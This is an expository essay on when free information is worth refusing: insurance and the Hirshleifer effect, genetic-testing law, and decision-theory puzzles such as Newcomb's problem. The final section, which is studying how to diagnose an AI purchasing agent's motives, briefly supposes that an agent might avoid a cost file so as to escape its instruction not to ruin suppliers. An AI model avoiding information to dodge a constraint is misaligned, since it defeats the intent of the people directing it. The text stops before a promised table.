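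If everyone hears the forecast, nobody gains. When the community learns that the harvest will be good, bad-harvest claims become worthless and the price of a good-harvest claim rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Everyone would like to sell their bad-harvest claims, but nobody will buy them. Everyone therefore eats what they would have eaten without the forecast, and their expected utility stays at 9.5370. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

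Good's theorem holds for the person with the secret because prices don't depend on what she knows. The forecast adds no corn, so her gain comes from the people who trade with her. She can gain even more by spending everything she has on good-harvest claims at 0.3, publishing the forecast, and then selling some of the claims at 0.5. This lets her eat more in both years and raises her expected utility to 10.8830. Hirshleifer suggests that Eli Whitney, who spent years defending his patent on the cotton gin, could have profited in a similar way, because he was the first to know that the machine would change the prices of cotton and land.

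### Two farmers who would pay for silence

The public forecast does no harm in this example because identical people have no risks to share. Suppose instead that a valley farm yields 200 units in a dry year and 80 in a wet one, while a hill farm yields 80 in a dry year and 200 in a wet one. Dry and wet years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the logarithm of what she eats.

If the farmers trade before anyone knows the weather, the valley farmer can promise the hill farmer 60 units in a dry year in return for 60 in a wet one. Each then eats 140 units whatever the weather. If someone announces before they trade that the year will be dry, the hill farmer has nothing to offer, because her promise to deliver food in a wet year is now worthless. She eats 80 units and the valley farmer eats 200.

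Before the announcement, neither knows which of them it will favour. Each faces an equal chance of 200 or 80, which still averages 140, but its expected utility is lower:

½ · ln 200 + ½ · ln 80 = ln √(200 × 80) ≈ ln 126.5

Each farmer therefore values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 126.5 units. If someone who knew the weather were about to announce it, each farmer would give up as much as 13.5 units to prevent the announcement. Hirshleifer similarly concludes that people with different endowments would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

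A less certain forecast does less damage. Suppose it will put the chance of a dry year at either 75 or 25 per cent. The farmers can still insure fully afterwards, but on terms that reflect the forecast, so the valley farmer ends up with 170 units if the forecast is 75 per cent and 110 if it is 25 per cent. Before she hears the forecast, this prospect is worth as much to her as a certain 136.7 units. In general, if the forecast gives a dry year probability *q*, she ends up with 80 + 120*q* units and a utility of ln(80 + 120*q*). This curve bends downwards when plotted against *q*, so forecasts that spread *q* out lower her expected utility. They raise a lone decision-maker's expected utility because Ramsey's curve for him bends upwards.

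A secret forecast would still be valuable to her. Suppose there are many farmers of both kinds, so one person's trades don't affect prices, and one dry-year claim trades for one wet-year claim. A farmer who secretly knows the weather can swap all her worthless claims for ones that will pay out.

| What happens before trading | What a farmer eats | Equivalent certain amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns the weather | 140 | 140 |
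| She alone learns it | 280 | 280 |
| Everyone learns it | 200 or 80 | 126.5 |

Each farmer would therefore welcome a secret tip and oppose a public announcement. But if all of them accepted secret tips, they would be no better off than if they had heard the announcement.

### When the loss disappears

The farmers lose only because they dislike risk. If they cared only about the average amount of corn, an even chance of 200 or 80 would be as good as a certain 140. Hatchondo summarises work by the economist Edward Schlee, which finds that better information before trading typically hurts everyone if the total to be shared is the same in every state, as it is for the two farmers, if some people don't mind risk, or if the economy behaves as though it had a single representative consumer.

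The news does no harm if the farmers exchange their promises before they hear it. If they then learn that the year will be dry, the valley farmer hands over 60 units and both eat 140, just as they would have without the news. Both are fully insured, so neither farmer's consumption depends on the announcement. The promises have to be binding, since the valley farmer would now like to cancel hers. Hirshleifer considered this order of events more realistic, because people trade all the time and will usually have adjusted to a risk before news about it arrives. They then have no reason to pay to hear the news or to prevent its announcement.

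News can also make up for the insurance it destroys if people can use it to produce more. Suppose each farmer has a spare plot that yields 10 units if she plants it for the right weather and nothing otherwise. Without news, one farmer plants for a dry year and the other for a wet one, and they share their harvests, so each eats 145 units. If they hear the weather before trading, both plant correctly, but each faces an equal chance of 210 or 90 units, which she values as much as a certain 137.5. They therefore still prefer no news. If the spare plot yielded 40 units, they would prefer the announcement, which would be as good as a certain 169.7 units each, compared with 160 without news. The break-even yield is about 23 units. Insuring before hearing the news would be better still, giving each farmer 150 units with the smaller yield and 180 with the larger.

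Secret information may not improve production. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, each member of the corn community can give up one unit now to grow 2.5 more units for either a good harvest or a bad one. At the original prices, the extra corn is worth 1.25 if grown for a bad harvest and only 0.75 if grown for a good one. Someone who secretly knows that the harvest will be good still invests for a bad one, because she can sell the bad-harvest claims for more than good-harvest claims, even though she knows they will turn out to be worthless. People change what they grow only when the news becomes public and prices move.

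People who disagree about the odds may even pay for news that will settle bets they have already made. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but finding out which horse is fastest benefits society by only $5. An owner who is sure of his horse might expect to win $90 in bets, which wouldn't cover the cost, but several such owners could share it and each expect to profit.

### When only the customer knows

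Insurance can also fail because one side knows more than the other, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose people each have $200,000 and may get an illness that costs $120,000. A test would divide them into two equal groups, one with a 20 per cent chance of illness and the other with an 80 per cent chance. Insurers sell only full cover, at a price equal to the expected claims, and utility is again logarithmic.

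Without the test, cover costs $60,000 and everyone keeps $140,000. If customers and insurers both learn the results, cover costs $24,000 for the low-risk group and $96,000 for the high-risk group. If only the customers learn them, the low-risk group won't pay $60,000. Insurers then have to charge $96,000, and only the high-risk group buys. The low-risk group goes without cover, which they value the same as having $166,500 for certain.

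| Who learns the test results | Low-risk person | High-risk person | Value before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $140,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Customers and insurers | $176,000 | $104,000 | $135,300 |
| Customers only | $166,500 | $104,000 | $131,600 |

Testing everyone makes people worse off whether or not insurers see the results. Once people have been tested, though, sharing the results with insurers helps the low-risk group and leaves the high-risk group no worse off. Sharing eliminates the adverse selection, which accounts for $3,700 of the loss in the bottom row. The other $4,700 is the Hirshleifer effect, which sharing cannot remove.

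If one customer took the test secretly while cover still cost $60,000, she would gain, because she could choose to buy it only if the test showed she was at high risk. Her prospects before the test would be worth $152,700, so she has the same reason as the farmer to look in secret.

Milchtaich considers an insurer that can buy information about the person it insures. If the insurer uses the information to decide whether to offer cover, she can infer something about her risk from the offer, and this changes what she will pay. In his model, the insurer buys no information, whatever the initial odds.

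News about a risk could also reduce demand for insurance, even where insurers would still sell it. In two large surveys and a laboratory experiment, Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2020), in *On Information and the Demand for Insurance*, found that people would pay more for cover when the risk was uncertain than when they knew it. This fall in demand is separate from the Hirshleifer effect, in which people still want the insurance but can no longer get it on the old terms.

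### Genetic tests and life insurance

Genetic tests can cause either problem. If insurers may use the results, a bad result can make cover expensive or impossible to get. If they may not, customers can know more about their own risk than their insurers do. Countries' laws balance these dangers differently.

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. But the Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, as the National Human Genome Research Institute explains in *Genetic Discrimination*. Some states go further. Florida forbids insurers to request or use genetic test results for any of the three, according to the Florida Institute for Pediatric Rare Diseases in *Protecting Genetic Information in Insurance* (2026).

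In Britain, an agreement between the government and the insurers' trade association limits insurers' use of genetic tests. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), a three-year review of the agreement, explains that insurers may never require anyone to take a test. They may ask for only one predictive test result, for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance. In 2023, 93 per cent of life policies were below that limit, according to the government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance annual report 2024*. Insurers could apply to add other conditions but haven't done so in over 20 years, and the review describes them as largely content. This suggests that adverse selection from predictive tests hasn't yet cost them much, though it could grow as testing spreads.

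Australia used to leave life insurers' use of genetic tests largely to industry self-regulation (Clyde & Co, *The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance*, 2026). A statutory ban has applied since 8 October 2026, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million (Cueto, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, 2026). Under the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* Act (2026), life insurers may not seek or use an applicant's genetic test results, or the fact that she or a relative has taken a test. They may still consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in her or a relative.

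The Australian ban lets an insurer use a result that a customer volunteers, as long as she consents in writing and it doesn't put her at a disadvantage. Someone with a good result could therefore get a lower price. If most people took tests and all the low-risk ones volunteered their results, those who didn't would be mainly at high risk, and their premiums could rise. In the example above, the outcome would move from the bottom row of the table back to the middle one, but this would not restore the $140,000 that everyone had before the test.

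The evidence that people refuse tests to protect their insurance is weaker than one might expect from the laws. Hatchondo cites a survey by Lerman and colleagues of people whose relatives had hereditary breast and ovarian cancer linked to the gene BRCA1. In the survey, 57 per cent declined a free test for the mutation. They gave the possible loss of health insurance as one of their reasons, but the 57 per cent includes people who refused for other reasons. Hatchondo also mentions a study by Quaid and Morris that found similar behaviour among people offered a free test for Huntington's disease. Both studies predate the American law of 2008, which removed the legal basis for the fear of losing health insurance.

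The British review has heard only anecdotes about people delaying predictive tests because of insurance, and the government plans to collect systematic evidence. PPS Mutual (2026), an Australian insurer, distinguishes people who feared how a result would affect their cover from people who feared the result itself. It describes a woman with a BRCA mutation who had surgery to reduce her risk and still faced higher premiums and exclusions for cancer. Her case shows that the fear about cover was reasonable, but an insurer's account of one customer can't show how many people that fear kept from being tested.

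A change in the law separates the two motives better, because it changes how a bad result affects someone's insurance but not how frightening the result is. If testing rises more in Australia than in comparable countries after October 2026, concern about insurance probably held some people back. If it doesn't, they may have been avoiding bad news, or they may not have heard about the ban. The Act requires a review every five years, which must cover unintended consequences and whether people can be reasonably certain how insurers will use their genetic information.

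Many people could also protect themselves by buying insurance before taking a test. Color's *How does genetic testing affect life insurance* tells the testing company's American customers that they may consider doing this for life, disability and long-term care cover. In Britain, an insurer usually can't change the terms of a life policy once the customer has agreed to them. She can then take the test and act on the result without losing her cover, like the farmers who trade before they hear the forecast.

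Someone who learns about a risk too early in life can't buy insurance first. A British study plans to test 100,000 newborns for more than 200 conditions, long before they could buy life insurance for themselves. But it returns only results about treatable conditions likely to appear within five years of birth, and the code exempts results that come solely from research.

The case for testing is strongest when a patient can act on the result. A woman who learns she carries a BRCA mutation can have preventive surgery. Until recently, people at risk of Huntington's disease had no comparable option. In a small trial reported in September 2025, a gene therapy slowed the disease by an average of 75 per cent over three years. If such treatments become available, people who refuse a test to protect their insurance will give up a greater medical benefit than they do now.

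The British review also warns that AI can now predict people's health very accurately from existing data, without a genetic test. A rule about genetic tests may therefore not keep insurers and customers ignorant of the risk.

### News and trading in financial markets

Investors also trade to protect themselves against risks, and an unexpected announcement can prevent this. Since 1994 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has normally announced changes in interest rates on dates published in advance. In January and April 2001 it cut rates between scheduled meetings. Hatchondo reports that Banerjee and Seccia found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings, but not before these two cuts. They concluded that the surprises might have left people worse off, if some of the usual trading was insurance against a change in rates.

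The trading figures can't show how much of the trading was insurance and how much was speculation, and they don't include any benefit from cutting rates sooner. But they illustrate why a timetable might be useful even to people who don't know what the central bank will decide, because they know when to have their insurance in place.

In ordinary trading, investors can often insure before news arrives. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4* that if investors have already shared their risks efficiently and agree on how to interpret the news, its release neither causes trade nor changes their welfare. Insuring early reduces the Hirshleifer effect but doesn't eliminate it, because some risks have no market and people don't all start investing at the same time. In Smith's example, if a company report perfectly revealed all future profits, anyone who got a first pay cheque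 afterwards would have no stock market in which to share the risk.

Disclosure can nevertheless be better than leaving investors to find out for themselves. Smith describes a 1985 model by Douglas Diamond in which investors can each pay to research a company. Those with favourable findings buy more of its shares and so take on too much risk, and many investors pay to learn the same thing. If the company publishes enough information, private research is no longer worthwhile. Investors save the expense and spread their risks better, although the publication also settles some risks before they can trade. Which effect is larger depends on the details. Smith compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because each investor would like to do research but all would be better off if none could. It would be best to prevent the research without publishing anything.

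Hatchondo describes another way information can help people share risk. In his model, rich investors can bear risk more easily than poor ones, so the poor should sell them risky shares. But investors can't see how many others are rich. A poor investor takes her own poverty as a sign that many others are poor too. If the share price is low, she attributes this to poor people's dislike of risk rather than to bad shares, so she is reluctant to sell. Rich investors make the opposite inference and are reluctant to buy. More precise information reduces this disagreement and encourages trade, but it also resolves some of the risk before investors can share it. Welfare can therefore rise or fall. If everyone received the same information as a public signal, this disagreement would not arise, and more information would only hurt them.

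Traders can also spend too much on information for reasons unrelated to insurance. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) presents a model in which errors in traders' private information affect the price, which shifts shares to the wrong people. Traders ignore this harm when they decide how much to spend. Under other conditions, they spend too little, because they also ignore how much others could learn from the price. Wasteful research by investors therefore doesn't by itself show that the Hirshleifer effect is present.

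When a drought forecast is public, a farmer can protect herself by storing grain, but she can no longer find a neighbour willing to share the risk. *The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) models how public information helps people protect themselves individually but makes it harder for them to insure one another through the market. Where market insurance is the better protection, society is better off without the information, even if it is free and precise. Even without the information, people buy too little insurance because they ignore how their own insurance benefits the rest of the economy.

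## Why would an evidential reasoner avoid free information?

Carl left his box closed because he thought looking would be a sign that it was empty. He has no rival, partner or insurer who might react to what he learns. Philosophers have studied reasons like Carl's mainly through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Yesterday a predictor, who is right nine times in ten, guessed what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She chooses after he has done this, so her choice cannot change what is inside.

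In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells compares two players, Eva and Casey. Eva reasons evidentially and takes only the opaque box. If she takes one box, it is 90 per cent likely to be full, so she expects $900,000. If she takes both, the opaque box is only 10 per cent likely to be full, so she expects 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. Casey reasons causally and takes both boxes, because doing so gets her $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds.

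### A peek into the opaque box

Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing. The look is free, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who receive the offer.

Once Eva looks in the box, her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents. If she sees the million, she can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, so she takes both boxes. If she sees that the box is empty, she can take nothing or $1,000, so she again takes both.

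She can work all this out before she looks, and it is bad news, because people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty.

| Eva's plan | Chance that the opaque box is full | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box without looking | 90% | $900,000 |
| Take both without looking | 10% | $101,000 |
| Look, then take both | 10% | $101,000 |

She would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. She would also refuse to look if the predictor were less accurate. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells considers a predictor who is right only 60 per cent of the time. Eva then expects $401,000 if she looks and $600,000 if she doesn't. With these prizes, she refuses to look whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

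The peek is worth nothing to Casey, because she will take both boxes whatever she sees and would take both without looking.

Skyrms points out that Eva may also have reason to avoid information that comes from her own deliberation. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells, two philosophers sympathetic to evidential decision theory, explored whether it might recommend taking both boxes after all. Once Eva notices that she is about to take one box, she already has the good news that this choice brings. If she would learn nothing more by going through with it, she might as well take the extra $1,000. But she must first decide whether to take this news into account. If doing so would lead her to take both boxes, she would rather act on her original calculation.

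### When the look is the symptom

Carl and Eva both show evidential information aversion, which means they refuse information because looking, or what they would do after looking, is bad news about facts they can't change. For Carl, looking is itself bad news, because the box is full for only 20 per cent of people who look. That would be true even if he swore to keep his box whatever he saw.

For Eva, taking both boxes is the bad sign, because the predictor rewards people he expects to take one box, whether or not they look first. If she could bind herself to take only the opaque box, she would be willing to look, although she couldn't use what she saw.

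Maher's *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (1990) gives an example of symptomatic looking, which Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (2023) simplifies. In the simplified version, a psychologist called Finkelstein has put one quarter in a black box and another in a white box. A player may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up. She gets both coins if she wins and pays $1 if she loses. She may look in the white box before deciding whether to bet, but never in the black one.

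Finkelstein has already predicted whether she will look, and his predictions are right six times in ten. If he expected her to look, he left the coin in the black box heads up. Suppose that otherwise he left it tails up.

Looking gives the player two pieces of evidence: what she sees in the white box and the fact that she looked. Even before she sees anything, the fact that she looked makes it 60 per cent likely that the black box's coin is heads up, although looking can't turn the coin over. Good's proof accounts only for what she sees.

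In this version the second piece is good news, since Eva wants heads, so it gives her no reason to refuse. To make it bad news, suppose Finkelstein leaves tails for people he expects to look and heads for everyone else, and his predictions are right nine times in ten. If Eva doesn't look, she is 90 per cent confident of heads and expects to gain 35 cents by betting. If she looks, the chance of heads is only 10 per cent. Even if the white coin always matched the black one, so that looking let her bet only when she was sure to win, she would expect to gain just 5 cents.

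### The same figures with and without a cause

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld describes a toy case in which deciding to observe lowers the chance of a good state from 0.75 to 0.60. To see how this affects the value of observing, suppose a photographer has an old roll of film. She can use it on a job that pays $100 if the film works and nothing if it doesn't, or take a $20 job that needs no film. She can check the film before she chooses.

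| | Chance that the film works | What she does | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check | 0.75 | Uses the film | $75 |
| Checks | 0.60 | Uses the film if it works, and otherwise takes the $20 job | $68 |

If checking left the chance at 0.75, she would expect $80 after checking, so the knowledge would be worth $5. The drop to 0.60 lowers that expectation by $12, so checking is worth minus $7. If the safe job paid more than $37.50, checking would be worthwhile despite the worse odds.

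The table doesn't show why the odds are worse. Perhaps she has to open the canister to check, which ruins one good film in five. Checking would then do harm, as running the engine to read the petrol gauge does in Pruss's example, and Eva and Casey would both leave the canister closed.

Or perhaps checking is harmless, but the shop guessed which customers would check their film and gave them older stock. Eva would still decline to check, because she expects to be the same $7 better off that way. Casey would check, because the film in her canister already works or doesn't. She therefore uses the same probability that it works whether or not she checks, and checking gains her $20 if the film is bad. If she puts that probability between 0.60 and 0.75, the check is worth $5 to $8 to her.

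Other people's reactions could also produce such a table. In Osborne's game, the informed player faces worse odds because her partner knows she is informed and changes his choice.

*Evidential and Causal Decision* explains why the formula for expected utility can't settle the disagreement. Both theories can use the same formula, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it. But an evidential reasoner requires states that her act gives no evidence about, while a causal reasoner requires states that her act doesn't affect. Each accuses the other of reasoning like the student who saw no point in studying for his exam.

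### Is Eva managing the news?

The philosopher David Lewis, who defended causal decision theory, accused evidential decision theory in 1981 of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news". For example, suppose Eva pays $500,000 not to look and then takes only the opaque box. She ends up $500,000 ahead if it is full and $500,000 behind if it is empty. Had she looked and taken both boxes, she would have had $1,001,000 or $1,000. Whatever the predictor did yesterday, she is $501,000 worse off than she could have been, and her payment has given her only a reason to hope that the box is full.

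Her defenders can answer that people who refuse to look end up richer. On average, those who pay the $500,000 and take one box come away with $400,000, while those who look come away with $101,000. Lewis reported that people who take one box had begun to taunt those who take two by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Wells accepts the figures but denies that they show who chose well. He imagines a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for players judged to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes only the opaque box ends up much richer than a green-eyed player who takes both. Yet the blue-eyed player gives up $1,000 every time, and the green-eyed player could never have done better. Their winnings differ because the observer gave them different opportunities. Likewise, the predictor gives more to people who are inclined to take one box.

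He also imagines people who look for free and then take only the opaque box, even when they see that it is empty. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, they average $900,000, far more than Eva has left after paying. If high average winnings proved that a choice was rational, it would be rational to turn down $1,000 and take only a box one can see is empty, which Eva herself wouldn't do.

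This weakens the argument from average winnings, but it doesn't show that Eva should take both boxes. People know their eye colour before they choose, so they learn nothing new about the observer's judgement from their choice. Eva would take both boxes in that game, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, her choice may be the best evidence she has about what is in the box.

### A game in which refusing costs money

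Wells designed a game to remove the difference in opportunity. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying looks pointless, because people who take the box for free gain $1,000 on average and people who pay lose $2,000.

After the coin toss has determined what is in the box, a predictor guesses whether the player will pay, and sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it holds the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off. In the other two cases he decides by tossing another coin. The player can see the light for free, but choosing without seeing it costs $2,000.

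If the predictor is never wrong, Eva expects the following once she has seen the light.

| | She pays for the box | She takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

The predictor never turns the light on when the box holds the bill and he expects Eva to pay. If the light is on, paying would therefore be a sign that the box holds the cheque, while taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the bill. If the light is off, taking the box for free would be a sure sign of the bill, while paying would leave a one-in-three chance of the cheque. Eva therefore pays in both cases and loses $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, which limits her average loss to $1,000.

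Casey looks at the light and takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, so she gains $1,000 on average. The cheque is in the box just as often for Eva as for Casey, so Eva can't blame her losses on bad luck or a hostile predictor. Wells concludes that evidential decision theory is wrong.

Eva's defenders might say that she loses only because she can't bind herself to take the box for free after seeing the light. If she could, she would do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so this can't explain why Eva does worse.

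The game shows that refusers don't always do better on average, which is a serious problem for anyone who defends Eva by pointing to her winnings. But it also shows that different averages can favor different choices. Among people who see the light on, and among those who see it off, those who pay do better on average than those who don't. Overall, though, those who pay do $3,000 worse, because they see the light on only one time in four, while those who don't pay see it on three times in four. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Eva follows the overall average before she sees the light and the average for what she has seen afterward, so she spends money to stop herself from switching.

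*Evidence and Rationalization* gives a related example in which a fair coin toss decides which of two boxes, A or B, contains $100. A predictor then sets a red switch and a green switch according to where the money is and which box he expects the player, Eva, to take. Eva will want box A if she looks at the red switch and box B if she looks at the green one, whether the switch is on or off. Before looking, she is indifferent between the boxes and between the switches. Wells imagines two people who reason like Eva, have agreed to share the winnings, and each look at a different switch. They know in advance that they will disagree about which box to take, and which box each will want. In his view, Eva can manage both the news and her own future obligations.

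### Foreseeable regret

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, objects that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision. But Eva knows that if she takes only the opaque box, she will wish she had taken the other $1,000 too, whatever she finds inside. Arntzenius calls his version of this requirement Desire Reflection, and argues that evidential decision theory violates it while causal decision theory doesn't.

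A reply, *Desire Reflection*, argues that such a violation would be surprising, because the principle follows from a similar one about belief. If every piece of evidence someone might receive would lead her to value an act at the same amount, she should already value it at that amount. This argument is sound for such cases, but it doesn't remove Eva's regret. She would value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 if she saw the million and at $1,000 if she saw that the box was empty, so she has no single amount to adopt in advance. Her ranking reverses because the chance that the box is full depends on which choice she is considering.

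### Causal reasoners can refuse too

Casey might also turn down a free look, as Maher showed. Suppose Finkelstein uses his original rule, with heads for people he expects to look, and is right nine times in ten. Casey thinks she is as likely to look as not, so she puts the chance of heads at 50 per cent. A bet that wins 50 cents or loses $1 is worthwhile only if heads is more than two-thirds likely. But she knows that after looking she will treat her own look as evidence and become about 90 per cent confident of heads. She will then bet, unless the white coin is strong evidence against heads. By her present estimate the bet loses 25 cents on average, so she prefers not to look. Eva expects the same bet to gain 35 cents on average, so she looks. Maher also proved that a causal reasoner who controls her later choices never has reason to refuse a free observation. If Casey had that control,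 she could look and then decline to bet.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes adding a rule to causal decision theory for people who lack this control. The rule, known as principled ratificationism, forbids any act that seems worse than some alternative once one supposes one has chosen it. If Casey supposes that she looks, heads becomes 90 per cent likely and looking seems better than not looking, so the rule permits it. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under certain assumptions, the rule never forbids a free look that is symptomatic, but it doesn't always require one. If Casey supposes that she doesn't look, heads becomes only 10 per cent likely, and the rule permits not looking as well.

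The proof also assumes that what the agent does after looking gives no further evidence about the facts. It therefore applies to cases like Carl's, where looking is the symptom, but not to the peek in Newcomb's problem, where the symptom is taking both boxes. The rule also sometimes forbids every option. In an example by the philosopher Andy Egan, pressing a button kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but you would rather live with them than die. You are fairly sure that you aren't a psychopath, but you are also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. If you suppose that you press it, you expect to die and would rather not have pressed it, but if you suppose that you don't, you are probably not a psychopath and would rather have pressed it.

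## How can one tell why an agent refuses information?

Suppose a company uses an AI purchasing agent to buy a part worth $100. The trading platform offers the agent a free file on the supplier's costs, which updates whenever they change, but the agent doesn't open it. From this alone, an observer can't tell whether the agent is bargaining cleverly, treating the file as a bad omen or following a rule.

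The agent has a good strategic reason to refuse the information if the supplier is like the one who had to retool for a single customer. Retooling costs him $10 and cuts his production cost from $120 to either $20 (a 40% chance) or $60 (a 60% chance). As before, he retools only if the agent won't see his costs, and the company then pays $60 and gains $40. If the platform tells him that the agent has opened the file, he doesn't retool and there is no deal.

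Once the supplier has retooled, the agent would do better to know the cost, because it could offer $20 whenever the cost was low. That would raise the company's average gain to $56. Opening the file therefore loses the company $40 while the supplier can still react, and earns it $16 once he can't. An agent that leaves the file closed only because the supplier would react should open it as soon as he has paid for the retooling. Most other reasons for leaving it closed would still apply then.

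### Ordinary reasons

The agent's instructions may forbid it to read cost files. The file may be confidential, or the supplier may have uploaded it by mistake. Opening it may take time or money.

The agent may also have overlooked the file. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted solutions where AI agents would come across them, and had another model classify why the agents didn't use them. On SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, each of the two models tested failed to acknowledge the solution in more than 96 per cent of the classified cases. The researchers found no case on any task in which an agent avoided a solution because it suspected a trap.

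Some models have the opposite habit of checking too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) describes decisions about whether to pay for a test before relying on an imperfect partner. In the 32 scenarios where the test wasn't worth taking, Gemini 3.8 Flash took it 26 times, GPT-6 Luna 13 times and GPT-5.6 Sol never. It is more surprising when a model that usually checks too much leaves a file unopened.

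Before looking for a deeper motive, one should therefore confirm that the agent knows about the file, is allowed to read it and can do so for free.

### Motives that don't depend on a rival

Some people refuse information because having it would be unpleasant. The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld use the example of a taxi driver who can spoil a mystery for his passengers by telling them how it ends. The passengers would be worse off knowing the ending even if they did nothing differently. Good's theorem doesn't cover such cases.

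Other people refuse information because they don't trust themselves to use it well. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study someone who can learn for free how much a pleasure will harm her later, but can't commit herself to future restraint. Suppose a dessert is worth 3 to her and will do harm of either 4 or 12, with equal probability. This morning she gives the pleasure and the harm equal weight, but at the table she will give the harm only half its weight. If she doesn't know how harmful the dessert is, she will weigh 3 against 4, half the average harm, and skip it. If she has learned that the harm is 4, she will weigh 3 against 2 and eat it, a loss of 1 by this morning's standard. If she has learned that the harm is 12, she will skip it, as she would have anyway. Learning the harm therefore leaves her worse off by half a unit on average.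 Carrillo and Mariotti also call this strategic ignorance, although the other player is her later self.

A diner can also avoid calorie information in order to eat more. In the *Strategic self-ignorance* experiment, 58 per cent of people ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and those most at risk then ate significantly more.

Ignorance can also excuse selfishness towards others. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang devised the standard experiment in 2007 (described in Grossman and Hua, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 2025). One person chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. In one version, taking the $6 leaves a stranger with $1 instead of $5. In the other, it gives the stranger $5 instead of $1. She can click a button to find out which version she is playing, and 44 per cent of participants didn't click. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 later studies, in which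 45 per cent of people (1,492 of 3,332) stayed ignorant, though the rate in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 per cent.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a broader meta-analysis, covers 6,531 people. About 40 per cent avoided the information, and people chose the altruistic option 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when experimenters gave it to them. But some of this ignorance probably comes from inattention. Grossman and Hua report that ignorance falls sharply when people must actively choose whether to look, and falls further when looking is the default.

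A purchasing agent told to bargain hard without ruining its suppliers could have a similar motive. If the file showed that its usual offer would put a small supplier out of business, the agent would have to pay more.

What someone avoids learning is also a clue to their motive. According to *Selective ignorance* (2026), people who avoided information about another person's payoff tended to choose less generously, while those who avoided information about their own payoff tended to choose more generously. An example of the second kind is a colleague who agrees to proofread a paper without asking how long it is.

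Finally, an agent may reject one of the assumptions behind Good's theorem. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows its position only to the true number and the two beside it. A bet that the number is odd costs 60 cents and pays $1, and so does a bet that it is even. Without looking, a person gives each bet a 50 per cent chance of winning and buys neither. If she looks when the hand is at 53, she can't rule out 52 or 54, so she thinks an even number twice as likely as an odd one and bets on even. She makes the losing bet at every position, so she can foresee before she looks that she will lose 60 cents.

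An agent may also refuse information because of her attitude to risk. In another of their examples, a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. In one choice, she can have $5 million if the number is from 2 to 11, or $1 million if it is from 1 to 11. In a second choice, both options also pay $1 million if the number is above 11, which makes the latter a certain $1 million. Many people take the chance of $5 million in the first choice and the certain $1 million in the second. Suppose she does too, and someone offers to tell her whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so whichever option she then prefers, she will have reversed one of her original preferences. If it is above 11, her options pay the same and the news is useless. So in at least one of the two choices, she has nothing to gain from the news, and it may lead her to take an option she now rejects.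 Some theories for agents with imprecise probabilities allow similar refusals. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, adds that an agent who isn't sure it will update correctly can be rationally required to refuse free information.

### Five tests

A researcher can separate these motives by changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether the agent still refuses. This is easier with software than with people, because the researcher can run the same agent many times from the same starting point.

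In the first test, the platform stops telling the supplier whether the agent has opened the file. In the second, it offers the file only once the supplier has retooled or passed up the chance, and can no longer affect the company. In the third, the platform tosses a coin to decide whether to show the agent the file and still tells the supplier the result, and the researcher asks which result the agent would prefer. In the fourth, the agent must commit to its offer where the supplier can see it before opening the file. The file is then useless, so the researcher offers the agent a dollar to open it, to see whether the agent minds. In the fifth, a sealed program reads the file and makes an offer using a rule the agent has given it, without revealing the cost.

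The table gives each motive's prediction, assuming that the agent has no other reason to refuse.

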